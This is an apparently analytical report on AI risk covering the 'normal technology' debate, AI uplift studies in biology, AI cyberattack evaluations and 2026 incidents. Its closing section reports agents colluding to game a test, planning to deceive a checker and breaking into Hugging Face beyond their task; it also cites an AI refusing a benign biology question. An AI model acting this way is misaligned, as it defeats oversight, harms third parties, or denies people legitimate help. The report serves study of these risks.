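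Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that it isn't useful to describe any AI as more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. They make an exception for chess and a few similar tasks, in which they think machines win through speed. On other tasks, they expect people with good tools to be close to the best possible result. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions can be tested. By late 2025 the best models forecast events better than typical members of the public but not as well as the best human forecasters. AI models have also beaten people in debating experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people in an experiment lose nothing by changing their opinion, which is a fair but limited reply.

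The claim's larger weakness is that it assumes the AI is on our side. If people lose control of a system, they cannot count its abilities among their own. They would have to rely on other AI systems to restrain it, and would need some reason to trust those systems.

### Resilience as a policy

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI causes disaster by acting against people's intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid 2024 YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid's path already determined whether it would hit, and better measurements soon ruled out a collision. They say a forecast of nuclear war is different because it depends on future events.

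It is doubtful that AI is comparable to the asteroid, because whether an AI causes a disaster also depends on what companies, governments and criminals decide in future, which no telescope can measure. Even if the comparison holds, it supports urgency, since astronomers responded to a 2 per cent risk by pointing their best instruments at the asteroid straight away. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want governments to make reducing uncertainty a leading aim, through research funding, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

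They mainly recommend resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and keep working, over nonproliferation, which would restrict powerful AI to a few actors. To counter misuse, they would put defences where attacks arrive. Email filters, safer browsers and trained staff already stop human fraudsters and would also stop many who use AI. For biological weapons, they would screen orders for genetic material and track dangerous substances. They argue that nonproliferation would give a few companies too much power and leave everyone relying on the same few models, so that one flaw could expose them all, as happened with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

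Kapoor and Narayanan returned to this in May 2026, replying to the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), who asked whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. By their account, he agreed with them that jobs had changed slowly but disagreed that the risks were normal, because AI models develop dangerous new abilities that even their developers did not expect. He thought this justified extraordinary government action.

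They reply that such action has serious drawbacks. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who did not cause them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The American government once tried to keep strong encryption out of general use because criminals would benefit, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later gave up most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Controlling uranium has taken decades of diplomacy and at times military force. With AI, they estimate that restriction can gain at most a few months before others catch up.

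A few months might still be valuable, because hospitals, schools and power companies need time to repair their systems. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limited access may help in the short run. They also admit that governments have been bad at resilience, which requires many agencies to cooperate and spend money, so the alternative to an imperfect restriction is often a defence that nobody has built yet.

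Resilience also has limits. A society can learn from a computer worm that shuts down websites for a week, but it might not recover from a pandemic that kills a third of its people, however good its institutions were. For harms that large, preventing the first occurrence matters far more than recovering well.

### Does slow mean normal?

Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about how fast AI will spread and still be wrong to call it "normal". Farming took about three thousand years to spread across Europe, but it changed how nearly everyone there lived. If AI took fifty years to take over most work and most decisions, no single year would look alarming, but people could still end up dependent on systems they could not correct. Gradual change gives people time to react, but they may not use it, as Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of social media shows. Harm from a recommendation algorithm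 is much harder to trace to its cause than a plane crash is, so researchers still argue about it and regulators have been slow to act.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the writer Scott Alexander, disputes six of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress faces strict speed limits, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, and that control without alignment is enough. It also argues against setting risks aside because they are speculative or not immediate.

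Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, replied that Alexander mostly talked past them. Much of his argument depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They think this would not lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles to powerful AI are external, namely the need for real-world experience and the institutions that must adopt the technology. They also said that "normal" does not mean predictable. Hardly anyone foresaw that chatbots would draw some users into delusions, while the widely predicted wave of AI election manipulation had not arrived. They denied that their view depends on AI progress slowing down, so neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change whether people accept it.

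This makes their position hard to refute with a test score, which is reasonable for a claim about society, but it could also make the position hard to refute at all. They do name one thing that would count against it, a discontinuity such as one from recursive self-improvement. In his July 2026 keynote in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful unless such a discontinuity occurs, and said he was not losing sleep over that possibility. Two months later, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) addressed that summer's escapes by AI agents and presented the pair's view as a middle ground between computer security experts and the AI safety community.

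The two camps agree on more than their titles suggest. *AI 2027*, the best-known rival forecast, describes AI systems that automate AI research and become superintelligent within a few years. In November 2025, several of its authors joined Narayanan and Kapoor in a statement published in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, that lists eleven points of agreement. Most importantly, both sides agree that AI is a normal technology before strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within the next decade. They define strong AGI as systems that learn, adapt and cooperate at least as well as the best humans and can do virtually everything humans can, faster and more cheaply.

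The two camps therefore disagree mainly about when it will come. Three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another fifty years. Both camps thought AI might soon beat experts on nearly every existing test but still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029.

They agree on policy more than one might expect from their forecasts, and people who call AI normal are not necessarily recommending less caution. All of them consider alignment unsolved and want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. None would let current AI run critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres by itself. They want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and governments that understand the technology. They also think a secret, rapid leap in AI capabilities inside one company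 would be dangerous.

### What carries over from each technology

We can use electricity as a guide to AI in ordinary business. Companies will probably take years to reorganise around AI, and faults will be easier to contain where engineers install safeguards that work like fuses. The comparison does not apply to attackers, who can use AI without reorganising first.

Aviation rules offer a model for regulating some kinds of AI. Lawfare, a website on law and security, describes how American rules cover a new aeroplane's approval, its maintenance, its pilots and where it may land, so that safety does not depend on any single check. Regulators can take a similar approach to an AI that reads medical scans or drives a lorry, because it has a known owner and a defined job, and its failures are usually visible. This approach does not work for a general model that strangers have downloaded and altered.

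Nuclear weapons are a useful comparison for how rival states behave when each fears the other will get ahead. They tell us little about how to control AI physically, except during training, which requires scarce chips and large data centres. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nuclear power is a better comparison for accidents, because those who run a reactor carelessly mostly endanger their own neighbours, and countries never raced to build unsafe ones. But radiation from a reactor accident can reach other countries, and faulty software can spread even further. In 1986, alarms at a Swedish power station over a thousand kilometres from Chernobyl gave the outside world its first sign of the accident there.

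Of these technologies, pathogens are the most like AI in that they can be copied and hidden, and cannot be recalled once released, so they are the best guide to what happens after someone publishes a dangerous model. The comparison fails on defence, because a software company can sometimes fix a flaw on a billion machines within days, and no vaccine has ever reached people that fast.

Some features of AI have no precedent in nuclear weapons, pathogens, aircraft or electricity. An AI agent can in principle both plan and copy itself, whereas a virus can only copy itself and an aircraft's autopilot can only follow a plan. An AI model may also learn in training, without anyone intending it, to recognise a safety test and behave differently during it. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran more cleanly during official emissions tests, as American regulators revealed in 2015, but people had programmed them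 to do so. Engineers can also ask an AI model to design its own successor, which they cannot do with a bomb, a virus, an aircraft or a power station. Narayanan makes his framework conditional on how far AI can do this without people, so measurements of that ability are better evidence about where AI belongs than any of these comparisons.

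## What AI adds to the risk of biological attack

Epidemics killed people long before computers existed, so the fact that AI could play a part in one does not show that it makes one more likely. To judge that, one needs to know the uplift, which is how much more someone achieves with AI than with the best means available without it:

Uplift = P(success with AI) − P(success with the best other means)

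Suppose 6 in 100 people can do a laboratory task using search engines, textbooks and videos, and 9 in 100 can do it when they also have an AI model. The uplift is 3 percentage points. Researchers often report the ratio instead, which here is 1.5. Ratios can mislead when success is rare. Going from one in a million to four in a million is a fourfold uplift, but it adds far fewer successes than going from 40 to 60 per cent, which is only a 1.5-fold uplift.

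The risk also depends on how many people try, and very few have. "Most people don't want to do terrorism," says David Manheim, who runs a research association on long-term risks, in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* The few who do want to kill on a large scale have seldom had the training to do it with a disease, and Amodei fears that AI will give them that training.

### Why a correct answer is not uplift

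Many warnings about AI and biology start from a demonstration in which somebody asks a chatbot a dangerous question and gets a correct answer. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, explain what is missing from such demonstrations. They propose measuring marginal risk, the risk that a technology adds to what society already faces. They wrote about models whose weights anyone can download, but their six steps suit any model:

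1. Name the threat, including who the attacker is and what resources he has.
2. Describe the risk that exists already, without the model.
3. Describe the defences that exist already.
4. Give evidence that the model adds to the risk, in spite of those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

A correct answer contributes to the fourth step only if the attacker could not have found it elsewhere and was held back by not having it. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against the list and judged six of them incomplete. The one on biology showed that an open model could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, but the same information was on the internet. They said the study could not by itself establish an added risk, though they did not call it wrong.

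SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, told the New York Times that a chatbot he had tested for its developer gave him steps he had not thought to ask about, with a cunning he found chilling. The companies reply that such output reflects public information. That reply is weaker here, because a search engine is little use to people who do not know what to search for. Still, Relman is an expert reading a conversation. Measuring how much the chatbot would help a novice requires a control group working without it, and nobody made that comparison.

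Researchers also have to decide what the control group may use. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 people planned, on paper, how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Ten used Reflection's new model, Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can already download. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. This comparison is sensible for a company deciding whether to release Beam, but it does not show how much either model helps beyond what the internet already provides. If each of ten successive models gave 10 per cent more help than the one before, every developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk while the total help grew 2.6-fold. A trial meant to judge the risk from AI as a whole should give the control group no AI. Many evaluations have no proper comparison at all, according to the *Frontier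 Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

### The sceptic's case, and Aum Shinrikyo

Sceptics who specialise in biology seldom claim that chatbots know too little. They argue that knowledge was never the main obstacle:

1. A biological attack needs a long series of physical steps, and a failure at any of them can ruin it.
2. The steps depend on materials, equipment, organisation and tacit skill, the kind of know-how that people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down.
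3. A language model supplies only text.
4. So it removes little of what stands in an attacker's way.

Olvera quantifies the first premise in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*. If an attack needs seven steps and each has a 50 per cent chance of working, the attack succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time, and help with one or two steps hardly changes that.

The usual historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s. It had a great deal of money, thousands of members, its own laboratories and some trained scientists. In 1993 its members sprayed bacteria from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but nobody fell ill because the strain does not cause disease. The cult turned to chemical weapons, and in 1995 it killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground. The argument is that if a rich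 organisation with scientists failed at biological weapons, a lone amateur with a chatbot will fail too.

The case is good evidence that biological attacks are difficult, but weaker evidence about why. Some of the cult's failures came from poor technique and an organisation in which it was unwise to report bad news. But using a harmless strain was a factual mistake that a knowledgeable adviser might have caught.

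Olvera's arithmetic also assumes that the attacker gets one try at each step. With three tries, a step with a 50 per cent chance of success per try succeeds 87.5 per cent of the time, and the chain of seven succeeds about 39 per cent of the time. AI could also make a difference without perfecting any one step. With one try at each step, raising the chance of success at all seven from 50 to 60 per cent would make the chain more than three times as likely to succeed. These figures are as invented as Olvera's, but they show that multiplying probabilities does not always favour the sceptic. Much depends on whether the attacker can tell that a step has failed and work out why.

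Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, considers the ability to troubleshoot essential and says a textbook cannot teach it. One reply is that a chatbot, unlike a textbook, can respond to a description of what went wrong, or to a photograph. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, which reports Imperiale's view, also gives scores from the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of such troubleshooting. Leading experts averaged 22 per cent on portions of the test. Novices using AI models scored 28 per cent, and the latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent on their own.

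So the models can do some of what Imperiale describes, at least in writing. However, novices working with the models scored only about half as high as the models did alone. The novices may have asked the wrong questions or failed to recognise right answers.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) dispute the second premise in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They work at SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the virology test. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, which many people could learn, and that it is risky to rely on attackers' inexperience for security.

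### 153 novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the question directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most of them work at Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt the kinds of work involved in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus is not known to cause disease.

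Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 had the internet, with every AI tool blocked. The other 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Nobody had a teacher or written instructions, so participants had to work out for themselves what to do and which supplies to ask for. They had 39 four-hour sessions and could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

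The five tasks were measuring small amounts of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing the virus and measuring genetic material. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome, which was how many people would complete the middle three. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

This result does not rule out an effect of AI. The number of people who succeeded differed by only one between the two groups, and when so few succeed, chance can easily hide a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, a trial like theirs would have detected the effect only 36 per cent of the time.

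They had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Others also expected a clear effect. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 47 specialists in biosecurity and virology and 30 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The forecast success rates were 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it.

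Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which uses the results of the many people who passed some tasks but not all. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 in 100 people would manage a task with the internet alone, the best guess is that 14 would manage it with AI, but any number from 7 to 26 fits the data reasonably well. Under this model, the probability that AI helped at all is about 85 per cent. Because the team chose this analysis after seeing the main result, it is less trustworthy than the registered one.

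The upper end of the interval supports the sceptic most. A tenfold effect would have shown up even in a trial this small, so it is unlikely that the models of mid-2025 turned novices into competent virologists. There is also no sign that the effect compounds across tasks, which should worry people who multiply probabilities. The estimate for the three core tasks together was 1.32, slightly lower than for a single typical task.

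An effect of 1.4 would not prove danger either. The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory with supplies on site. They did each task separately, some in simplified form, and none had to hide their work or produce anything that could hurt people. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks, and he could ask a person for help, which the trial's rules forbade. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps recorded, so more of its members might have finished if given more time.

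### Was it the hands or the advice?

The trial's details do not fit the tacit-skill argument very well. Keeping cells alive takes sterile technique and the ability to recognise when they look unhealthy. Biologists traditionally learn these skills from a mentor, and the team had expected novices to struggle. Yet 55 per cent of the internet group succeeded, compared with 69 per cent of the group with AI, a difference narrowly short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 62.5 and 80 per cent, a statistically significant difference. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, so people can evidently learn some of what is called tacit skill from videos.

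Many more people failed at assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty lies in knowing which pieces and supplies to choose, and the models often got this wrong. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said the models would quickly give plausible but wrong answers. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) similarly reports that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, based on a review of the participants' conversations by researchers from SecureBio and RAND. Lack of practical skill was therefore not the only barrier.

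This explanation is less reassuring than the sceptic's, because new models can bring better advice within months but don't improve a novice's manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues contrast a model from mid-2025 that recommended the wrong materials and method with one from 2026 that recommended the right ones. They compare only the advice, so it is still unknown how many more novices would finish the work with the better advice. Hong and colleagues also found that the people who used the models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them little.

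Nobody appears to have published a completed laboratory trial with models from 2026. Reflection said in November that it was in the early stages of running some. Until such results arrive, the best available comparison is between trials on paper and trials at the bench. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) collects many of them (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear):

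| Who ran it | Participants | Setting | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 small teams | On paper | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | On paper | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory | No evidence of uplift |
| Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025 | 10 novices | Laboratory | Leaned towards AI, but too few people to tell |
| Scale AI and others, 2026 | 57 novices | On a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
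| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory | No significant uplift |

In trials of written planning, the measured benefit of AI grew as the models improved. The 2024 trials found no benefit, but in 2025 people who drew up plans with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it. Laboratory trials have not shown a comparable effect so far, though two of the three were very small. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

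### What the developers say about their 2026 models

Anthropic sorts its models by two thresholds. A model that reaches the first, CB-1, could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use chemical or biological weapons that already exist. A model that reaches the second, CB-2, could do the same for new weapons, by replacing expert researchers or speeding up their work.

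In the system card released with Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it did not reach the CB-2 threshold. The company called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers who already had ample resources. In July Anthropic also placed Claude Opus 5 above the CB-1 threshold and below CB-2.

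A company that treats a model as CB-1 applies the safeguards that such a model would need, and it may do so because it cannot rule the danger out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their precautions in 2025 for that reason. The classification is therefore compatible with the laboratory trial. It is also compatible with Anthropic's view in June that its smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, gave only limited uplift to people who otherwise lacked the ability to develop such weapons, though Anthropic was somewhat uncertain about that too.

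These judgements rest on automated tests, attempts by experts to get dangerous help out of a model, and trials with people. Anthropic did all three for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026. Biologists with doctorates earned 64 per cent of the available marks with the model and 37 per cent with the internet alone, a statistically significant difference. As in most such trials, the participants produced only written work, and the graders did not consider even the best plans fully workable.

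Outsiders have checked little of this. The testing organisation METR examined Mythos 5 and agreed with Anthropic about the model's ability to do AI research, a finding unrelated to biology. A group called MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's biological and chemical findings for the next version, Mythos 5.1, and urged the company to commission independent assessments and run larger trials with people. The group also noted that the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May, but Mythos 5.1 came out in September.

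Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the major models and reported in December 2025 that they could reliably write laboratory instructions for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. This is independent evidence of a capability, but it includes no comparison to show the uplift. Hong and colleagues made that comparison, with some money from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies. The forum had a representative on the trial's advisory board but no authority over the design. Britain has since founded an AI Biosecurity Lab, which is meant to make sure that AI companies' products do not help anyone build a weapon. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the lab up to £200 million on top of £100 million from the government, so the two companies could provide two-thirds of its money.

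Safeguards also limit how much of a model's ability the public can use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two forms of a single model. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain work in biology.

The safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, are strict enough to get in the way of ordinary science. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a researcher reports that Opus 5.5 refused, on biosecurity grounds, to answer a colleague's question about preparing patients' samples for genetic analysis. Kimi K3 and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, both free to download, answered it, and DeepSeek's answer cost five cents. The colleague, a molecular biologist, gave their best answers 85 per cent, ten points more than he gave the older Opus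 5.

One harmless question graded by one person cannot show how well open models answer dangerous questions, but it does illustrate Kapoor and colleagues' point about baselines. When another model will answer, a refusal protects nobody, and the marginal risk of answering is close to zero. Safeguards on the leading models therefore protect people only while open models remain clearly worse at the dangerous parts.

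### Novices, states and trained experts

The evidence suggests that AI helps novices a lot with writing plans and answering questions. With 2025 models, the benefit for laboratory work was modest and uncertain. Newer models give better advice, so that benefit has probably grown, but nobody has measured by how much. Novices matter because there are so many of them, but their chance of success without AI is so low that even a several-fold increase could leave almost all of them unable to succeed.

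At the other extreme, a government that wants a known weapon gains little from a chatbot, since the secret Soviet programme managed without AI. AI could help more with new weapons, because even a large staff is short of ideas and time. These include designs beyond anything in nature, like the combination of pathogens in RAND's extinction scenario. Anthropic's warning about attackers with ample resources also concerns new weapons, but it is the developer's judgement and can't be tested with a randomised trial on weapons programmes. Governments have also mostly refrained from using biological weapons for reasons that AI does not remove, such as the fear of retaliation and of infecting their own people.

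Trained experts lie in between, and the case for added risk is strongest for them. They already have the practical skill that sceptics consider the bottleneck, and they can spot an answer that looks plausible but is wrong. They mostly lack knowledge outside their own speciality, which a model supplies. One expert can be enough to carry out an attack. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing dangerous bacterial spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army laboratory, working alone, but he killed himself before any trial. If the FBI was right, one man with training and access killed people with bacteria, which Aum Shinrikyo had tried and failed to do.

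A team from Stanford University and the Arc Institute also used specialised AI models to write complete genomes for viruses that attack only bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. The researchers were highly skilled and had a laboratory where they could test the designs, some of which failed. As far as anyone knows, AI has not done anything like this alone. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project or obtaining materials for one.

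The laboratory trials, however, have all tested people with little or no experience. Biologists with doctorates have taken part only in exercises on paper, so how much AI helps is least certain for the people most able to use that help. Hong and colleagues' design would also work for these biologists if it used harder tasks, a harmless virus and current models.

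## What AI can do in cyberattacks, and what the agent incidents of 2026 show

A cyberattack can be carried out entirely on computers, whereas a model's advice in biology has no effect until someone acts on it in a laboratory. The attacker writes instructions for one computer to attack another and sees the result of each attempt in seconds. An agent that can write and run programs can in principle carry out the whole attack, so the fact that AI is only software is not reassuring here.

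Cyberattacks also avoid most of the bottlenecks that slow other attacks. An agent doesn't have to buy materials or keep cells alive, and a failed attempt sets it back very little unless a defender notices. Luuk allowed that an intelligent agent could pull ahead quickly in this case.

An attack on computers can hurt people, but people who can work without the computers limit the harm. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine, but engineers drove to the substations and restored power within about six hours. In June 2024 criminals disabled the computers of Synnovis, a company that analyses blood for London hospitals. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments, and one of them later found that a long wait for a blood test had contributed to a patient's death. As far as anyone knows, neither attack depended on AI.

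### From a weak network to a hardened one

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks by having them break into a "cyber range", a simulated computer network. One range, called The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model averaged 16.

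A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The improvement may be partly luck, since two equally good versions would show a gap that large more than a third of the time. But the newer version was also the first to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs pumps and valves. The older version had got stuck on the office computers that come before the industrial ones.

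Long chains of steps are supposed to protect people, as in Olvera's calculation for a biological attack. To complete 32 steps in 60 per cent of attempts, a model needs an average chance p of getting past each one such that

p³² = 0.6, so p ≈ 0.984

A model can succeed at a computer task 98 times out of 100, a rate no beginner reaches with a laboratory procedure. This is partly because the model can retry a failed step, dozens of times if necessary, and check immediately whether it worked.

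The Last Ones is an easy target, however. The model starts with access to the network, which nobody is defending, and it isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI also tracks how long a human expert would need for the individual hacking tasks that the best models complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, which is nearly a sixfold increase per year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but AISI could no longer tell by how much, because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more and the two models solved almost all of those.

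AISI spent five months building a harder test, a range called Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The range has much stronger protection, and its builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would get through. In December 2026, AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had got through in all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, also succeeded in every run it completed, but took almost three times as long. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had come out only months before, failed every time.

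AISI published many reasons to interpret this result cautiously. It had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the protections in Windows. Software defences were running, but no person was watching the network or responding to the attack. The network was small and had none of the online services that most companies rely on, and a mistake in its set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, as saying that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, and was no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

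Some of the differences point the other way. Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI did not give the models a human partner or the best available tools, and it regards its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A criminal also does not need to succeed reliably. If an attempt costs c and works with probability p, the average cost of a successful break-in is

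c / p

If an attack that costs $168 per attempt worked on only one real company in a hundred, each success would cost $16,800 on average, far less than the ransoms criminals often demand from companies. The one-in-a-hundred rate is hypothetical, because nobody has published a real figure, and defenders who noticed the first attempts could warn everyone else. But an attacker who can choose among thousands of targets only has to find the weak ones.

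OpenAI's public versions have safeguards against such use, so a criminal would need to get around them or use a model without any. Open-weight models, which people can run without safeguards, trailed the best models by six to ten months on AISI's cyber tests in 2025. AISI has since found a narrower gap, though it does not know whether open models will match the latest jumps in ability as quickly. Hospitals and councils may therefore have less than a year to repair their systems after the best models gain a new ability.

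### The espionage campaign of 2025

Attackers were using AI for much of their work before any model completed these ranges. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed the Chinese state sponsored had used Claude in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

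This is misuse rather than loss of control, since the software did what its users wanted. It is the only large case from that period with an estimate of how the work was divided between the AI and people, and that estimate comes from Anthropic, which sells the model. Outside researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical details needed to check the estimate. Anthropic said that Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, or presented public information as secret, so people had to verify its results.

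It is hard to judge how much AI added to the attackers' abilities. States have spied through computers for decades, and a well-funded agency could have broken into the same organisations without Claude. AI supplied labour, so one operator could supervise many intrusions at once. That matters more to a small gang than to a state, because a small gang has never been able to hire a hundred skilled hackers.

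### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-known attack of 2026 happened in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. Nobody had ordered the attack. OpenAI, Hugging Face and a group of outside investigators have each published an account.

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to turn the flaw into a working attack. To prove the attack worked, the agent had to fetch a piece of hidden data called a flag. Under the instructions, only attacks that used the specified flaw counted. OpenAI ran the agents in a closed environment meant to keep them apart from one another and off the internet.

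Many of the tasks in ExploitGym were unintentionally impossible, because some of the flaws could not be used for an attack. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

On July 8, agents found a way to leave messages where other agents could read them. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them joined this improvised message board. They had posted more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and the reasoning they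 wrote out as they worked.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They did not submit the flags because they had concluded, from a published description of ExploitGym, that a second program would check how they had obtained them. Some agents began organising hundreds of others into projects to deceive this second program, and one agent alone sent out hundreds of assignments. OpenAI was not running the check, so the agents could have got a perfect score immediately by submitting the flags.

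The attack on Hugging Face began as one of these projects. Agents had seen that the company hosted records of similar tests and looked there for clues about how the checker worked. About 700 agents took part, starting on July 11. Wijk and colleagues found that, among the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours, over 90 per cent joined quickly. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but gave helping the other agents as a reason to go ahead. At least one agent called the attack malicious and did not take part.

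In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator-level access across several. They ran commands on 41 of the worker programs that process datasets for users, collected passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also took some private data, including a 731-megabyte file from another user's account. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said on July 16 that the company had found no tampering with its public models and datasets and was still checking whether the intruders had reached customers' data. At that point the company knew that AI agents were responsible but did not know whose agents they were.

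Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running, and the investigators do not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13. OpenAI could have stopped the attack by switching off its agents, but it did not connect them with the break-in until July 20, a week after it had ended and four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

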